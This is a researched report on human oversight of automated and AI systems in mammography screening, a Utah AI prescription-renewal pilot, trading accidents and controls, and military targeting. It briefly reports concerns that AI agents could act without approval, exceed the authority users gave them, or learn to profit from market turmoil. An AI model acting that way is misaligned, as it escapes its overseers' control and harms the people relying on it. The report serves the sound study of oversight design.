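Even if doctors sometimes follow AI's mistakes, its benefits to patients may outweigh the harm. In a randomised colonoscopy trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. The most complete evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

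Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists still read the mammograms of half of the 105,934 women. For the other half, an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to inspect.

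| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row counts interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the trial's best measure of what the AI and the radiologists missed together. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 compared with 93. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the fall could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The improvement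 in sensitivity was statistically significant.

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group. If every woman would otherwise have had two readings, that leaves an average of about 1.1, so roughly one woman in nine had a second reader. The AI therefore reduced human input by removing second readings where it scored the risk as low. It never cleared a woman by itself, and a radiologist who saw something suspicious in a low-scoring image could still act on it.

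Radiologists in MASAI may well have missed some cancers because the AI had not marked them, as the British readers did. Such misses would count against the AI group, and would appear in its interval cancer figures if the cancers were found before the next screening. The results are therefore good evidence that over-reliance did not cancel out the benefit of AI in this programme. They do not show how well the radiologists would read without AI after years of using it. The trial also tested only one AI system in one country, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

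### Prescriptions renewed without a doctor's review

Software that no clinician reviews has to meet a different test, because nobody can catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a retinal screening system, its makers tested it in 900 people with diabetes against targets set with the agency. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the retinal disease it screens for and caught 87.2% of those with it, so about 13 in 100 people with the disease would get a false all-clear.

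American law is more lenient towards software that advises a clinician. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software is exempt from the FDA's rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Janhonen and colleagues argue that this review can exist in name only. If nobody could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, they write, the software is replacing the clinician's decision, regardless of how its makers describe it.

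Utah is running a pilot with Doctronic's prescription software. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) granted the company relief from state rules without endorsing or approving its product.

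The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out the state's conditions for the pilot. The software may renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

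In the third phase, the first person able to notice a mistake will usually be the pharmacist or the patient, who may not know what the software asked or overlooked. A physician who finds the mistake when reviewing a sample of cases can prevent the next one, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also argued that ordinary renewals often get limited individual review. The software may therefore compare better with doctors' usual practice than with the careful assessment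 the board had in mind.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate.

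The 97% figure, which Doctronic has cited publicly as agreement with doctors, was calculated in a way that favours the software. Only cases that the first physician had questioned went to a second, so the second review could raise the figure but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and could see what the software recommended, which may have influenced them. But a physician's question does not prove that the software was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board reported that physicians agreed with the software about as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

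At these rates, the software would recommend about 720 of every 1,000 renewal requests, and a first physician would question about 65 of those 720. If physicians stopped approving each renewal and instead reviewed a random tenth, they would see only six or seven of those 65, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral overly cautious in 31% of them. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more cases. That could remove some justified referrals along with the needless ones. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the state said the caution was welcome in a new system and it was in no hurry to reduce it.

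The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began, so these results come from a system with a human in the loop and cannot show how safe it will be without one. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state's programme had added pilots by three more companies.

Doctronic has reported no adverse events, but its AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Even if every harm had been noticed and reported, finding none in 600 renewals would be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 200. The medical board worried about patients staying for years on a drug that no longer suits them, a harm that could not have appeared in nine months.

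## Finance: errors that outrun the people supervising them

A trading program can lose more than the firm can afford before anyone has worked out what is wrong, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI system's advice usually has time to think it over. Two well-documented accidents show how supervisors run out of time, and why much of the protection in financial markets now works automatically.

### The time a correction needs

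People can correct a running system only if they finish before the damage becomes unacceptable. Let *n* be the time they take to notice an error, *d* the time to decide what to do and *a* the time to do it. If the error costs money at a steady rate *r*, and *L* is the largest loss the firm can accept, the condition is

*n* + *d* + *a* < *L* / *r*

A firm that can accept a loss of $10 million has ten minutes to stop an error that loses $1 million a minute, but only one minute if the error loses $10 million a minute. Better alarms and training help people respond sooner, while slowing the system down gives them more time. A firm can also have the system stop automatically at a set limit, so that the loss no longer depends on how fast anyone reacts.

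The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used similar arithmetic to justify a new rule for brokers. In an example from the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If its supervisors take two minutes to detect the fault, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

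### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Less than two years later, a similar fault occurred at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, though Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a setting that activated the old code.

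The old code split each customer's order into smaller ones, and should have stopped once it had traded enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the code. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

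Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each minute the fault lasted. At that rate, its staff would have had less than a minute to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the orders to keep the loss to $10 million.

Knight's staff had a much longer opportunity to fix the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., when it had not yet cost anything. From about 8:01, almost an hour and a half earlier, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the program and reported an error in the old code. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read messages of that type.

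When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, a rate that would have exceeded the limit in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

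The correction then failed at the second step, judging the error. Technicians tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have let them stop trading without waiting for a diagnosis. Stopping would have delayed customers' orders, but that delay has to be weighed against losses of $10 million a minute.

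### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup, a person made the error and software carried it out. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. This account draws on notices from two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

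The trader did check the order, but a data feed was down, so the software replaced the missing price with −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and continued, although other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest, called "soft blocks", all at once without reading the whole list. A second pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This differs from approval fatigue, which builds up over many separate requests, because the system let the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

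| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| The trader's intended sale | $58 million |
| The order as entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop 58 of the 349 orders | $248 billion |
| The trader confirms the rest | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejects seven on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend 242 during the selling | $163 billion |
| Actual sales before the trader cancels | $1.4 billion |

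Automatic controls stopped most of the order, but Citigroup also benefited from the trader's choice of selling program, which was meant to spread the sales over the rest of the day. The program sold about $100 million of shares a minute for nearly 14 minutes. One designed to sell as quickly as possible would have left much less time for a correction.

Selling began at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report, saw a figure that made no sense and traced the mistake. The order was cancelled at 09:10:30, after several attempts. Noticing the problem took about ten minutes, and deciding and acting took another three and a half. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

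The teams monitoring trading did not help. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not pass on any of 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The covering team's staff were phoning other trading desks and checking the news to learn why the market had fallen. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

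The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. The London desk had only a $2 billion limit on each company's shares, which in principle would have allowed an order of almost $700 billion across 349 companies.

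### What carries over to AI

Neither accident involved a system that learns. Knight's server ran obsolete instructions, and Citigroup's software carried out a mistaken order largely as designed. The accidents are therefore evidence about supervision, but not about whether AI systems resist correction.

The time condition applies to any system that acts quickly, including an AI agent that trades or makes payments. Such an agent could make supervision harder. Knight's technicians could in principle find the faulty code, but an agent's bad decision may not come from any particular line of code, so diagnosis could take longer. Its errors may also be less obvious than a $444 billion order, and a long series of slightly bad trades might never trigger an alarm.

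### Controls that do not wait for a person

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) relies mainly on checks made before a trade. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside set limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally control these checks itself instead of relying on its customers' assurances, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

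A legal duty to have automatic limits does not guarantee that a firm will put them where they are needed. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and the firm's compliance staff had concluded that its controls met the requirements. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

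European law is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages their programs send. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. A similar control might have stopped Knight's server early, because it kept repeating orders that were already complete.

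The same regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At its average rate, Knight would have lost about $850,000 in five seconds, so a prompt alert could have let staff correct the error while the firm could still afford the loss. But an alert only shortens the time it takes to notice a problem, and Knight's staff would still have had to decide what to do.

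Firms must also have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) explained that this does not require a single button covering every system. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after 20 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Stopping can also do harm if a firm is halfway through a set of trades meant to offset one another, so the regulation requires firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market.

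Automatic limits work only if the people they constrain cannot easily remove them. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not legally binding, advises that traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, or get around it by splitting an order into smaller pieces. It says that overriding a soft block should require an active step, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entering the details would have given Citigroup's trader another chance to notice the number in the wrong box.

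A limit that is too low stops legitimate trades, and one that is too high lets errors through. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share once its price moved by 5%. In March 2020 it raised the threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and did not review it again until after the accident. It has since restored the 5% threshold and added a hard block in London on orders worth more than $4 billion in total. That would stop a repeat of the $444 billion mistake. But if a trader entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the order would be well below the new limit, and a person would still have to notice the error.

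### The crash of May 2010 and the five-second pause

Exchanges have their own automatic controls, which respond to prices rather than to one firm's orders. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official investigation, reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Other investors were also selling heavily, and there were too few buyers.

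At 2:45:28, an automatic control on CME Group's Chicago exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own control, but the timing in the official account supports its explanation.

The five-second pause helped because it interrupted a cycle in which falling prices led to more selling. It was too short for a supervisor to investigate a faulty program, and it did not fix the fund manager's program, which continued selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. The pause covered only one market. At about the same time, trading in many individual shares was breaking down, and some sold for as little as a penny.

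Declines of 7%, 13% and 20% now trigger circuit breakers across the American market. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes shorter pauses for its futures. In the last hour of the trading day, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour stops trading for two minutes. These controls protect the market from a general collapse but are less useful for catching one firm's error, so firms still need their own limits. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the whole market did not fall far enough to trip a breaker.

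### When loan officers overrule the algorithm

Lending allows more time for human oversight. A loan officer can usually take an hour or a day over an application, which is long enough to review it, but it is hard to know whether overriding the algorithm improves the decision.

Whether loans made by override are worth making depends on what a default costs. Suppose a lender earns $800 on each loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on each default. It makes money on average as long as fewer than about 11.8% of borrowers default. If officers override the algorithm and approve 100 applicants it refused, the lender gains $12,000 if ten default and loses $22,000 if 15 do. Loans made by override can therefore default more often than the lender's other loans and still be profitable.

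Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge, because when an officer refuses someone the algorithm would have accepted, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. The lender could find out by granting a random sample of those loans anyway, but each default would cost it money. Without such a test, officers who refuse many good applicants may look careful because the loans they approve perform well.

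Field evidence is mixed. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than loans assessed by people, and their default rate was 6.8% lower. The algorithm and people did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, and the algorithm's advantage was greatest on risky and complex ones. The common plan of letting software handle easy applications and referring difficult ones to staff may therefore give staff the loans on which they do worst compared with the algorithm.

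Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, found that involving risk managers in mortgage decisions at a European bank reduced default rates by more than half. The bank required a risk manager to approve applications whose credit quality fell below a cut-off, which let Berg compare similar applications with and without this review. Some of the applicants the risk managers turned away might have repaid, so a lower default rate does not by itself prove that the bank made more money.

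The results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Jansen and colleagues compared an algorithm with human underwriters, whereas Berg measured the effect of adding a second, independent check to a process that already involved loan officers. Neither isolated the effect of officers overriding a modern AI model. To find out whether its own overrides help, a lender would have to allow them on a random share of applications and compare the profits, including profits from loans it would otherwise have refused.

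### Regulators on AI agents

AI agents could combine the speed of trading software with the judgement that lenders expect of their staff. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists the types of agent that American brokerage firms are starting to explore, including agents that analyse the market, devise a trading strategy and carry out the trades. Ruppert, who wrote it, is an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reason in so many steps that their decisions are hard to trace.

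FINRA has been less precise about what firms should do. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as expecting at least some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both, and as warning against a "set-it-and-forget-it mindset". Ruppert's article states that it creates no new requirements and that existing rules still apply. In its report for 2027, FINRA again calls for tighter controls on AI, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

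European supervisors are also applying older rules to AI. In a 2026 briefing, ESMA acknowledges that the EU's main trading rules do not specifically mention AI, and recommends that firms cover it in the yearly self-assessment those rules already require. It warns that many small adjustments to a model could add up to a major untested change. It also says that a trade counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any part of the order, such as its price or timing, even when a person must approve it. Human approval therefore does not exempt a firm from the automatic limits.

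The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to make market turmoil more likely because they can profit from it. Limits on order size might not prevent this, because each order could be small. In September, Britain's FCA said that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reported in October that many authorities were still at an early stage of tracking how firms use AI.

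Agents have meanwhile reached ordinary investors. In June 2026, Democrats on a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC to explain its approach to agents that trade through retail brokerage platforms. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, they were concerned about investor protection, the duties of brokers and the accountability of AI developers. An investor using such an agent has no monitoring team and may not look at the account for hours.

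The same arithmetic applies to agents that make payments. Suppose an agent can pay invoices of up to $5,000 each, at a rate of ten a minute, and its supervisor checks once an hour. If a fault starts just after a check, the agent could send 600 payments worth $3 million before the next check, all within the limit. An hourly cap of $50,000 would stop the agent after a minute at that rate, even if no one was watching.

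## Military targeting: approval at high speed and volume

Armed forces usually promise that a person will decide whether to use lethal force, whereas a spending cap can stop a payment agent without anyone watching. The person approving a strike may have only a minute to decide, may see only what the software displays, or may have learned in training to accept its recommendations. A human then formally makes the decision, but their approval gives little protection against the software's mistakes.

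### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The system's radar tracks approaching objects, its software classifies them, and its missiles destroy those that pose a threat.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply because its equipment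 had a fault that the crew did not know about. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

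The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost everything they saw and had learned favoured firing. US Central Command's investigation found that they had followed their procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The weakness was therefore mainly in the design of the system, the rules and the training, so telling the crew to be more careful would not have fixed it.

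In April 2003 a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement among three groups adds little assurance if they rely on similar radar tracks and have had the same training.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The table shows the effect of this ratio, assuming the system detects all nine missiles.

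| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |

The middle row is close to what happened, counting only the mistakes that led to a launch. The system wrongly fired on only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, yet two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, 96% of alarms would have been real even at the error rate in the last row. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* similarly argues that automation would have made more sense against heavy missile attacks than in skies full of friendly aircraft.

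The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over Patriot, better identification equipment and better communications. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, warned that adding an operator is not enough. He wrote in a paper quoted by Breaking Defense that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. CNAS (2017), the Washington research institute that published the paper, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

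People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Giving operators more control, which would have helped the Tornado, would therefore not have helped the airliner.

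Crews still mistake friendly aircraft for threats, even with better technology. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing missiles at the Navy for months. The crew had mistaken the jet for a missile, and made the same mistake with a second jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. The Navy's investigation found that the officer supervising the engagement did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of the mistake.

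### Who follows wrong advice about a target

Accidents show that crews can follow a wrong classification, but not how often they do or who is most likely to. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

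In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether this adviser had finished extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI relied most on the AI's advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If that is right, a short introduction to AI could make operators rely on it more, and only deeper training would reverse this.

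However, changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The curve therefore shows how much people relied on AI, but not whether they relied on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and AI background. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser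 had finished testing as when it had not, whereas testing made little difference to the comparison group.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this implies that people kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. The 45% figure probably overstates their distrust of AI, because many had presumably answered correctly already and had nothing to change.

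The comparison is encouraging for the Army, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a threat that the AI has missed. Participants also had no commander waiting for an answer and risked nothing by disagreeing, so the results are weak evidence of whether an officer would feel able to refuse.

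### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of approval without scrutiny concerns Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the magazine's report that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", although the army knew that the system was wrong in as many as 10% of cases.

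If those figures are right, the check could not have caught most of the errors. It would miss every man whom the software had wrongly marked, because confirming that a target is a man does not show whether he belongs to an armed group. A fuller check was unattractive because it would have taken much longer. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

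The Israeli army rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. This would move responsibility up the chain of command without making the strikes more accurate. Officers show automation bias when they overlook errors because the software is usually right. But if they pass targets because commanders have accepted a 10% error rate, they are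 carrying out a policy, and training them to be more sceptical would change little. The public evidence does not settle which account is closer to the truth, but records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would help.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and prioritise targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the version used in the 2026 war on Iran ran Anthropic's Claude.

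The United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of that war, 28 February, or one every 86 seconds, in a barrage that Maven made possible. If each person worked 12 hours that day, a staff of 2,000 could give each target 24 hours of combined work, while a staff of 20 could give it about 14 minutes. These figures are only illustrations, because the number of people who worked on the Iran strikes is not public and planners can vet many targets before a war begins. But they show that saving labour can also remove most of the human attention that might have caught an error.

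One of that day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab. Keating puts the death toll at more than 150, mostly children, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that about 120 children died.

Accounts differ on what went wrong. Keating considers outdated data the likely cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

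Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, places the responsibility on people. The Decoder quotes him as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. This is a form of skill fade, although he attributes it to a change in the military's priorities, not to automation.

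These explanations can all be partly true. Software can correctly process an outdated record, and a hurried officer can then approve the result. An officer who checks the target against the same database will miss the error, so a second check helps only if it uses an independent source, such as recent satellite images. The note about the school would have been such a source if someone had seen it in time.

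To weigh the causes, investigators would need to know whether the note was visible in Maven, who reviewed the target, and how long they took. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Keating reports that Palantir has since upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This is a sensible precaution whatever the cause, so it is not an admission that the software was to blame. It will do little if the second review relies on the same outdated records.

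### A false report about a Chinese ship

Software can distort a military decision without proposing a target. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces had prepared to seize a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An intelligence report had wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

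Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

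The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers assume that a document in the standard format has been through the normal checks. Everyone who later read this one had the authority to question it, but they had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied its main conclusion.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) confirms that officials called off the operation, so human correction worked, but very late. Preparing to board a ship takes time, which gave someone a chance to recheck the report. An air strike based on the same report might not have allowed time for that.

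The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating adds that it remains unclear how officials found the error, so a routine check may have caught it, or somebody may have happened to be suspicious. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while knowing less about where their information came from.

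### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, missions and circumstances. Human judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling it.

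Supporters can defend this flexibility with the Patriot example. A rule strict enough to protect friendly aircraft in a crowded sky could leave a battery defenceless against a missile barrage. The drawback is that the standard is hard to fail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado exercised some judgement in the one minute they had, and the directive's wording alone does not settle whether that was enough.

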